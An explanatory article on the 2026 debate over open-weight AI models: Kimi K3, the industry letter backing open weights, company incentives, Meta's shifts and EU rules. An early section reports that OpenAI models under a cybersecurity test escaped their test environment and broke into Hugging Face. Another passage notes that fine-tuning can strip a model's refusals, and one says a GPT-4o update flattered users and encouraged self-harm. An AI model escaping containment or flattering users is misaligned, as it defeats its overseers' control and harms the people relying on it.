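# Technology companies' support for open-weight AI models and the debate over limits on the most capable systems

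## What open-weight release is and how the 2026 dispute began

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. Many well-known chatbots run on closed models, whose weights stay on servers the developer controls. Customers send requests to those servers and get back answers. Governments, companies and researchers have argued since 2023 over whether developers should be free to publish the weights of the most capable models. The argument intensified in July 2026, when a Chinese company announced an open-weight model close to the best American ones while officials in Washington and Beijing were weighing restrictions.

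### What a downloader can do

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets the weights and is the expensive part. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The trained weights are stored as a file that costs almost nothing to copy. Kimi K3, the Chinese model at the centre of the July dispute, has 2.8 trillion weights. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

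Anyone who has the file can run the model privately. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident that shows why a company might want to. OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing AI models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in with closed frontier models, but this required sending them real attack commands, and the safety filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company therefore ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 logged events in hours, without any of its sensitive data leaving the company.

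A downloader can also look inside the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release let outside researchers do safety work on a system near the frontier. And a downloader can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, perhaps to handle a minority language or draft legal documents. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning too, but on their own servers and under their own rules. A downloader faces no such rules and can use the same procedure to remove the model's trained refusals.

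A copy of an open-weight model on a customer's own machine also keeps working whatever happens to the developer, while a closed service can change or disappear. For example, FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) recounts that the US Commerce Department placed controls on Anthropic's newest products in early June 2026 because of their hacking abilities, and later lifted the controls.

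Running the model is harder than getting the file, though. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the company's launch announcement, recommends a cluster of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, so most K3 users will rent access to it. Willison found seven providers offering it through one marketplace on the day of release, most at Moonshot's own price. These customers gain a choice of supplier, but they still send their data to someone else's computers.

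### Open weights, open source and the range of release

Journalists and officials often call these models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, issued a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. To make those freedoms real, the developer must provide three things:

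- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete source code for training and running the system;
- information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The third item does not include the data itself. Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to common questions, explains that the law often forbids sharing data such as medical records, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Volunteers tested existing models against the definition. Pythia, OLMo and T5 passed, while Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and Grok, from Elon Musk's company, failed because they lacked required components or had incompatible licences. SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024) reported that Meta rejected the definition at once.

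K3's licence alone would disqualify it as open source. A company that sells access to models as a service, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over any twelve months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Moonshot consistently describes K3 as "open weight", but the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) calls it open source.

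Licences restrict only people who follow them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it. The paper concludes that physical access to the weights matters more for governance than the legal terms, which seems right where misuse is concerned.

Developers can also choose levels of access between "open" and "closed". *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a seven-step version of the same idea. The table below follows the seven steps, except that its last example comes from the Open Source Initiative's list. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model.

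| Form of release | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Build the model into other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model through the developer's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download, run and modify the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
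| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study the training process, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | All of this, without use restrictions | OLMo (AI2) |

The biggest change comes between the fourth and fifth rows. In the first four, the developer can still see requests, refuse them and shut the service down.

### Distillation, and why nobody can undo a release

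A model can be partly copied even if its weights are kept secret. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The student picks up some of the teacher's behaviour at a fraction of the cost, and developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The contested practice is distilling a competitor's closed model in bulk, through fraudulent accounts or in breach of the competitor's terms. If the developer then publishes the student's weights, anyone can download a model with abilities that came from the closed one.

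A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, as Casper and colleagues show with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. That August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people have since downloaded more than three million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have issued a corrected model, but it could not have made anyone switch or deleted the copies people had already downloaded.

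Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but a determined person can find a copy that someone else has stored or re-uploaded. The developer also cannot see what people do with the model, since no requests pass through its servers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists partial substitutes, such as monitoring publicly hosted derivatives and using fingerprints that let investigators trace a modified model to its origin. Fingerprints are harder to preserve once outsiders can alter the weights.

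This makes timing very important for governments. They can respond to harm from a closed model after it occurs, but a rule about open weights has most of its effect before publication, when the evidence is mostly prediction.

### History: from Llama to mid-2026

The public dispute began with Meta. In February 2023 the company gave AI researchers access to LLaMA, a family of language models, including the weights, which had leaked by early March (Guzman, 2023, *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*). On 18 July Meta chose to go further and offered Llama 2 free for research and commercial use (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*). It restricted its largest rivals, however, by requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get its permission (Robison, 2023, *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*).

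Meta (2023) published a statement of support alongside the model. Signatories included the investor Marc Andreessen, executives from Nvidia and Hugging Face, and the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI. The statement supported opening "today's Llama models" but contained no commitment about later ones.

Opponents focused on those later models. *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29)* called people to Meta's San Francisco office that September. It argued that anyone could remove the safety measures from published weights, and that more advanced models would have more dangerous abilities. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, the largest statement on the other side, followed a month later and gathered 1,821 signatures. It conceded that people could abuse open models but replied that the same was true of closed ones, and called openness "an antidote, not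 a poison". Mozilla posted it the day after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, according to New America's *Responsible Use* (2023).

That order told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, to study the matter. NTIA (2024) reported on 30 July 2024 that the government should watch for risks but not restrict the weights of existing models. In its *Recommendations*, the agency judged the evidence too thin either to justify restrictions now or to rule them out later. It proposed measuring a "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open models matching it, because restrictions work best before an ability is openly available. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks.

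In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. Chinese developers had particular reasons to publish their models' weights. American export controls limited their supply of advanced chips, and USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a US congressional commission, describes a Chinese strategy of open development and rapid deployment while the leading American laboratories concentrated on expensive frontier models. In November 2025 Z.ai's head of product said that overseas users would not adopt the company's models unless they were open.

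Washington at first responded by competing. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 called for "leading open models founded on American values" and described their value as "geostrategic", in passages quoted by FedScoop (2025). Two weeks later, OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since 2019. Meta was moving away from open release by March 2026, when the commission noted reports, relayed by longform.social, that the company's next generation of models would be closed.

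### July 2026

China's doubts about open release became public first, on 7 July, when Reuters reported that the country's Ministry of Commerce had spent a month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others about limiting foreign access to China's best models. The talks covered both open-weight and closed models, including some not yet released. Quartz (2026) repeated Reuters' caveat that the ministry had set no timeline and might adopt no limits. Trivium China (2026) described the dilemma. If a Chinese company published a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, Americans without access to such a model at home could download it and use it to attack China. But cutting off foreign users could ruin the market share that Chinese companies had won through open release.

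On 16 July, nine days after the Reuters story, Moonshot announced K3. The company offered it immediately as a paid service and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Moonshot conceded that K3 "still trails" Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. But Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers in blind comparisons preferred K3 to every leading American model for building the visible part of websites, though it warned that early demonstrations might make the model look better than it was. Within days, demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity and the company stopped taking new subscribers, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights would let other companies serve the customers Moonshot was turning away.

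Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), published on 20 July, reported signs that the US government might ban advanced Chinese models. It relies on unnamed sources, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department commented. It describes several attempts in 2025 to counter Chinese AI, including a plan to put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would cut off American access without a licence. According to the article, officials wary of regulation stopped all of these attempts, but some of those officials had since left. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, had publicly objected the day before the article appeared, writing that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition".

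The first official statements stopped short of calling for a ban on open weights. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had complained in an April memo about foreign companies exploiting American models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). Now he accused Moonshot by name of large-scale covert distillation, but in the same statement defended ordinary distillation as vital to open innovation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table". According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration believed Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable.

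Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not think distillation could explain away K3's performance, and the researcher Nathan Lambert also thought its effect was overstated. Neither denied that Moonshot had used distillation. Ball's doubt carries some weight because his employer competes with Moonshot. If he is right, a crackdown on distillation would slow Chinese open models without stopping them.

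By the end of that week, the US government had praised open models but threatened Chinese companies, and the Chinese government was considering limits on models that the city of Beijing was advertising. On Friday 24 July, three days before K3's weights were published, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies released their letter asking policymakers to support open-weight AI.

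## Who supports open-weight release and in what ways

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a three-page letter of 24 July hosted by Microsoft, is mostly advocacy, with its requests near the end. The signatories compare open weights with the open-source software of the 1980s, which now supports most of the internet. They argue that open models let a startup or a university use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices for every task, keep many companies in competition, and spare customers from depending on one supplier.

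### What the signatories ask for and what they concede

They want policymakers to:

- give startups and researchers more access to compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run models;
- invest in shared training assets, which they list as datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks;
- avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas";
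- leave distillation alone as a technique, and use targeted legal and commercial measures against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models".

The first two would presumably cost public money, but the letter doesn't specify an amount, an agency or a bill. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models that began in August 2025, is more specific. Its *Towards fully open models for US research & industry* recommends that several American laboratories train open models, with 10,000 or more leading chips, and warns that spreading the investment over many small projects would not produce leading models. The letter's wording would fit either this policy or the different one of helping startups and researchers in general.

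The meaning of the third request depends on the word "premature", but the signatories do not say what evidence would make a restriction timely. The letter is therefore open both to people who oppose all limits and to people who would accept them once a model had shown a dangerous ability. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* described the letter as a campaign for "unrestricted" open-weight AI, which goes further than the text. The loose wording probably attracted more signatories. According to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026), Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said when Amazon signed that the company backed the letter's broad direction but that parts of it needed further definition.

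The signatories' position on distillation is closer to the White House's than the timing suggests. The letter separates ordinary from covert distillation, much as Michael Kratsios had that same week. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, still found the passage surprising. The meaning of "unlawful" remains unsettled. A company that distils a competitor's model through ordinary paid accounts may breach the competitor's terms of service without clearly breaking any law, and the letter gives no guidance on that case.

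The letter does not mention China, Moonshot or DeepSeek, although the signatories published it four days after reports of a revived push to ban Chinese models, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out. The omission lets them present open weights as an American cause at a time when the strongest open models are Chinese. It also means a government could support American open models and ban Chinese ones while claiming to have followed most of the letter. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, noted the awkward fact that President Xi Jinping had made his own appeal for openness and against "overstretching" national security in AI a week earlier, at a conference in Shanghai.

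The signatories concede that open weights "carry real and distinct risks". A developer loses control of the weights on release, and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They respond that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'. The letter does not mention biological weapons.

The signatories' call for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" fits badly with this concession. Such protections would come too late for the model that caused the harm, though they could still cover the next one. The letter does not address this problem.

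### How the list grew from 25 names to more than 270

Press counts of the signatories vary by a factor of ten, mostly because reporters counted on different days. The launch version of the open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 names. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reported 50 by the morning of 26 July, China time, in *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026). Willison counted 235 on 2 August. Microsoft's page gives "more than 270" as of 3 August, and Microsoft has since stopped adding names.

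The dated versions also correct a smaller error by IT之家, which grouped the startup investor Y Combinator, one of the original 25, with the newcomers.

OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX all joined after the launch:

- **OpenAI** was on the list by 26 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said on launch day that he was "glad to see" the support, as The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* reported, but his company had not signed.
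- **Google** was also there by 26 July.
- **SpaceX**, whose SpaceXAI business sells computing capacity, signed over the weekend of 25–26 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* (2026). Elon Musk had given the letter his "full support" on the Friday.
- **Amazon** announced its signature on 27 July.

OpenAI and Google did not sign the text on Friday but signed it on Saturday or Sunday. Waiting brought them no changes, since the launch and August versions differ only by a hyphen in "open-weight".

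Anthropic did not sign, and Axios called it the only frontier laboratory to decline (*Anthropic's lonely island*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that he opposed a ban on open weights but wanted mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Axios' description is accurate only for American companies. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list either, though they had little reason to sign a letter about American leadership. The absence of Ai2, the American non-profit behind the fully open OLMo, is more surprising. The list shows who endorsed a policy statement and is therefore a poor guide to who releases models. The number of signatories also slightly overstates the number of independent organisations, because it includes both Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, and both IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat.

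Reports differ on who led the effort. Axios credited Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, while Willison wrote that Microsoft "shepherded" the letter. Both accounts are partly right. Microsoft collected the signatures, and Huang publicized the letter by making it the subject of his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views.

### Signing and lobbying

Signing a letter is the weakest form of support because it requires almost nothing of a company. The letter was only part of that week's lobbying. Nearly 200 startups made a similar plea to the White House the day before it came out. On the same day, journalists asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had given $26 million to a political committee supporting President Trump, about a possible ban on Chinese models. According to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), he would not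 say directly that he opposed one, but he repeated that "having more models is a good thing".

Lichtenberg wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned Washington about the risks of strong Chinese open models. OpenAI's warning is compatible with its support for open-weight release, but the list of signatories shows only the support.

After the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July. The alliance wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). The Next Web counted 37 members. The founders include SpaceXAI and Thinking Machines, an American AI developer that is not on the letter's list. Nvidia wrote in its announcement that "The world needs both closed and open models", close to what Huang had written three days earlier. The campaign does not oppose closed models, and could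 hardly do so, since so many of its members sell them.

### Publishing weights

Publishing a model takes more commitment, because the developer pays for the training, gives up some of the revenue it could have earned by charging for access, and cannot undo the release. But developers vary greatly in how much they give away. In November 2025 the ATOM Project found around 20 laboratories releasing high-quality open models in the United States and around 20 in China. The American models tended to be smaller and to have more restrictive licences, and the project judged their impact "far more muted".

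By August 2025, models built on Alibaba's Qwen made up more than 40% of the new language models appearing each month on Hugging Face. The share built on Meta's Llama had fallen to 15%, from nearly half in the autumn of 2024.

Licences also vary widely. The most permissive in common use, Apache 2.0 and MIT, come from open-source software and let almost anyone do almost anything with a model. Other developers write their own licences. The American startup Liquid AI uses terms close to Apache 2.0 but restricts companies with annual revenue of $10 million or more. The Chinese company Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 are much looser by this measure, with a threshold of $20 billion.

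The table lists ten organisations' signatures and releases. Most of the American releases come from the ATOM Project's list of 23 November 2025. Developers release new models every few months, so several entries are probably out of date.

| Organisation | Signed the letter | Open-weight release and licence | What it keeps closed | How openness affects its revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 24 July | Nemotron Nano 9B v2 (2025), Nvidia's own licence; Nemotron 4 planned as of March 2026 | Chip designs and much of the software that runs on them | Helps: more people running models means more chips sold |
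| Microsoft | 24 July | Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning (2025), MIT | Most commercial software; it also sells OpenAI's closed models | Helps its cloud business and reduces its dependence on OpenAI |
| Meta | 24 July | Llama 4 (2025), Meta's own licence | Its next generation of models, according to reports in March 2026 | Indirect: free models weaken rivals that charge for theirs |
| Google | By 26 July | VaultGemma 1B (2025), Google's own licence | Gemini, its main model family | Mixed: open models compete with Gemini but run on Google's cloud |
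| OpenAI | By 26 July | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025), Apache 2.0 | Its GPT frontier models | Mostly hurts: customers gain cheaper substitutes |
| IBM | 24 July | Granite-4.0-h-1b (2025), Apache 2.0 | Much of its business software | Helps: it sells software and services around models |
| Mistral | 24 July | Mostly smaller models as of November 2025, normally Apache 2.0 | Some commercial models | Mixed: attracts customers, some of whom then run the model themselves |
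| Hugging Face | 24 July | SmolLM3-3B (2025), with data and code | Software behind its paid services | Helps: more models bring more users to its site |
| Moonshot AI | No | Kimi K3 (July 2026), Moonshot's own licence | Training data | Mixed: spreads K3 widely but lets other companies host it |
| Anthropic | No | None | All its Claude models | Hurts: customers gain cheaper substitutes |

The table's third and fourth columns show a consistent pattern among the largest signatories. Google and OpenAI publish small or older-generation models and offer their best ones only through a paid service. By signing, they defend other companies' freedom to release frontier weights more than any practice of their own. As of July 2026, Moonshot had most recently published a model near the frontier. It was not asked to defend anything in the letter and had the most to lose from a ban.

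### Hosting, tools and money

Weights are of little use to most people unless they are easy to run, and many of the letter's signatories make them easier to run. Hugging Face stores the files. Ollama and LM Studio make programs for running models on personal computers, and Unsloth makes software for fine-tuning them. Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten sell access to models running on their own servers. Amazon has offered open-weight models since 2023 through Bedrock, where it also sells Anthropic's Claude. In practice, these hosting companies determine whether a model as large as K3 reaches anyone beyond specialists.

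Nvidia provides the largest sums. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, according to *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The money covers model development, computing infrastructure, research staff and an "ecosystem" of developers working on Nvidia's hardware. That month Nvidia also formed a coalition to build open models. The coalition's first model would form the basis of Nemotron 4, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Companies Say the Risks of 'Open' Artificial Intelligence Models Are Worth It*.

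Reflection, an American startup that Nvidia backs, has signed a contract for computing power, which is stronger evidence than a plan to spend. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reported that after an initial ramp-up Reflection would pay SpaceXAI $150 million a month through 2029, or roughly $6 billion in total, for access to a data centre full of Nvidia's GB300 chips. SpaceXAI is selling the computing power, and Nvidia benefits both as an investor in Reflection and as the maker of the chips. Reflection had yet to release a notable model when the ATOM Project compiled its list in November 2025, so the deal shows how much money investors will commit to an open developer before seeing what it produces.

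### Membership of open-source bodies

Companies also support openness by joining organisations, though membership can be weak evidence of support for open models. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that houses many shared software projects, signed the letter at launch. Its members work together on code, which a company can do for years without publishing a model. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta founded in December 2023, is more relevant because it promotes open development of AI itself, but even a founder may not keep its best models open, as Meta's later retreat shows.

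The ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project differs from both because individuals sign it. Its supporters include Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face; Oleksii Kuchaiev, a research director at Nvidia; Ali Farhadi, listed as the head of Ai2; and several professors at Stanford. It also goes further than the July letter by asking developers to share data and training methods along with the weights. Few of the companies that signed the letter do this.

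### Who gains from open weights

Axios suggested that a company's business model helps predict its position on open weights. Nvidia sells chips, and every organisation that runs its own model needs hardware. Nvidia would rather have thousands of customers than a handful of giant laboratories, and some of its biggest buyers, including Google and Amazon, also design their own chips. 吕 adds that open models built around Nvidia's hardware could make that hardware the industry standard.

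Cloud providers sell computing for whichever model a customer chooses, so they benefit from offering more models. Microsoft has a second reason to support open models. 吕 describes it as OpenAI's largest shareholder and reads its signature as a hedge against depending on one closed supplier.

Companies such as Replit and Perplexity, both among the first 25 signatories, build products on top of models. A good open model lowers their costs, and those that stay with a closed supplier can use it to bargain for better terms. Their investors benefit in turn. Most startups cannot afford to train a large model from scratch, and 吕 argues that restrictions would make investments from firms like Andreessen Horowitz go less far and leave those firms fewer chances to sell their stakes at a profit.

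Closed-model developers have the most to lose from open-weight release. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and their valuations depended on customers paying for access. Cheap models of similar quality would force their prices down. Axios noted, however, that restrictions could also hurt them by making AI more expensive and slowing its adoption.

Chinese developers gain customers who distrust American suppliers. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. The company said the shutdown proved that American models were unreliable, and its shares rose 33%, The Next Web reported.

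### Why an interest does not refute an argument

Both sides used these interests to attack each other. Bill Gurley, a partner at the investment firm Benchmark, wrote that open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy". David Sacks warned the industry to watch the company "like a hawk". Amodei conceded that a ban would protect American laboratories like his from competition, but said this "has never been my goal", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The critics also have stakes. Gurley is a venture investor and signed the ATOM Project's appeal, and Kai-Fu Lee, who joined in the criticism, founded a Chinese open-model startup.

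Attempts to explain companies' positions by their motives proved unreliable that week. On 25 July 吕 interpreted OpenAI's absence as a defence of its commercial barriers, but OpenAI signed within about a day. On 26 July IT之家 relayed an explanation from Forbes that Amazon had stayed out because it was Anthropic's largest investor, but Amazon signed on 27 July. Large companies have several interests at once, so an observer can usually find one that fits whatever they do.

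Knowing a company's motive does not settle whether its argument is right. Nvidia would profit from more open models and Anthropic from fewer, regardless of whether those models help defenders or terrorists. If commercial interest were enough to dismiss a claim, almost everyone in this dispute would be ruled out, leaving no evidence to weigh.

A speaker's financial interest matters more when readers have to trust the speaker. An Nvidia vice-president told Axios that open development "produces stronger defense". Outsiders cannot easily check such a general judgement, and his employer's sales are a reason to ask for evidence. By contrast, the account of Hugging Face using an open model to investigate its break-in describes a specific event that other people can examine. Admissions that weaken the speaker's own case also deserve more trust. For example, Amodei granted that a ban would shield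 his company, and the signatories wrote that developers cannot control weights after releasing them.

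## What public support commits a company to, and what the law requires

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter make requests of policymakers but no commitments of their own. Nvidia and its co-signatories never use the word "we" in the text or mention their own release plans. They seem to expect closed frontier models to stay on sale, since they advise organisations to reserve "frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and to use cheaper, specialised models for everything else.

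A company can therefore sign the letter and keep its best model closed indefinitely without breaking its word. OpenAI and Google both signed, and in August they still generally kept their most advanced models closed (Fortune, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson described open source as part of "democratizing access" within a national framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, though the company had not explained how that framework would work. None of this contradicts the letter. Signing does little more than make it embarrassing for a company to campaign for a ban later.

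### From a signature to a statute

Companies and governments have stronger instruments than a letter. The table runs from the easiest to escape to the hardest.

| Commitment | Who can enforce it | Whether the company can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of support | Nobody | Yes, at any time |
| Company release policy | The company's own management and board | Yes, at any time |
| Published safety framework with conditions for release | Mostly the company itself; in California, the attorney general can penalise large developers that break their own | Yes, though California requires a published justification for material changes |
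| Licence on weights already published | Users can rely on it in court, and the developer can act against users who breach it | Usually not for copies already out, if the licence is irrevocable; later models can carry different terms |
| Contract or funding condition | The other party or the funder | Only on the agreed terms, or by breaking the contract and facing the consequences |
| Statute | A regulator, a prosecutor or the courts | No; only the legislature or a court can remove it |

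Stronger commitments do not necessarily require openness. Safety frameworks set out when a company should hold a model back, and the statutes described below mostly concern testing and disclosure. A licence protects openness, but only after the developer has chosen to publish. For example, the Apache 2.0 licence grants perpetual and irrevocable rights, so a developer that regrets using it can change the terms for its next model but not for one already released under it. Some software licences, known as copyleft, also require anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code, which Apache 2.0 does not.

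OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation stated that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The words "seek to" and "when applicable" make it hard to tell which model OpenAI would have had to publish, or when. In February 2024 Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued in a California court, arguing among other things that OpenAI had broken a founding agreement to make its technology available to the public. He dropped that suit in June, before any ruling on that claim, and filed a different one in federal court two months later.

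### How Meta changed its policy

Meta was the best-known corporate supporter of open weights, and it has changed course twice since 2024. On 23 July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* alongside the Llama 3.1 models. He argued that open models would be safer and would spread power more widely, and that releasing them cost Meta little because it did not depend on selling access to models. His support was conditional, although the letter reads like a permanent position. Three months earlier he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would not release a model openly if its abilities changed qualitatively and release seemed irresponsible.

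A year later Zuckerberg put the reservation in writing. In *Personal Superintelligence*, an essay Meta published on 30 July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* reports that on an earnings call the same day he denied that his thinking had particularly changed, because Meta had always opened some models and kept others closed. This was accurate but understated the shift, since Meta had until then built its reputation in AI on publishing the weights of its main language models.

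On 8 April 2026, Meta announced Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs. Ars Technica reported in *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) that the model would be proprietary, though Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open-source models.

Meta began to act on its public support for open weights on 10 August, seventeen days after it signed the July letter. It released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0 (Thurrott, *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version of its Most Powerful AI*). Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta also promised to open a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks".

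Meta did not release the weights it had promised in August until 15 October. In the meantime it released two stronger sets of models. Muse Spark 1.3 came out on 2 September, and Constantin (2026) wrote in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the company had not decided whether to publish its weights. On 12 October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced two more as "our most capable models", available through Meta's API and its coding tool. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model whose weights it released has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them (its active parameters) to process each fragment of text. The company said the model could run on two high-end Apple desktop computers.

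Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, called this a reversal, which is fair relative to April, but it is a partial return to the openness of 2024. Meta now releases the weights of a model that would have been its best a few months earlier, under its own licence with "limited commercial terms", and sells access to its current best model.

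If anything, Zuckerberg now argued more forcefully in public for openness. He told Axios in August that he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks other people raised, and he wrote that a policy delaying American releases "even by a month" could endanger American leadership. In a passage that Fortune quoted, he also opposed restricting foreign open models and wanted the government to remove "hurdles" for American ones. Like the letter, he asked the government to act, while Meta kept the decision about each of its own models.

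### Conditions that companies set for themselves

Meta gave Muse Spark Open, released in October, extra safety training because the weights would be public. It also tested the model under its Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which covers what the company considers the most severe risks, and reported that the model met the thresholds for release. An earlier Meta framework, from February 2025, provided for withholding a model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack.

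Meta published detailed results in a model card, a document that accompanies the weights, and said that a full evaluation report would be "available soon". The weights were on four download sites before outsiders could read the full report. The order matters because nobody can take back weights once they are published.

Zuckerberg also said that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether releases met them. This is better than leaving both jobs to the team that built the model, but it is a weaker check at Meta than at most companies because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes that elect the board.

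OpenAI set itself a different kind of condition for releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its researchers first fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. OpenAI released the original model after concluding that even the fine-tuned version fell short of the "High" level in the company's safety framework. This tests an open-weight model better than checking whether the original refuses harmful requests, because attackers can do the same fine-tuning. However, OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the test and judged the result itself.

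Passing such a test does not oblige a company to publish anything. Meta reported no safety failure with Muse Spark 1.3 but still had not decided whether to release its weights.

### The European Union's exemption and where it ends

The EU's AI Act places duties on anyone who supplies a general-purpose AI model in the Union, even for free, so putting a model's weights on a public download site normally counts as supplying it. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine model developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

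Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law, publish a summary of the model's training content, keep technical documentation for regulators, and give information to companies that build on the model. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the last two duties if they publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model freely.

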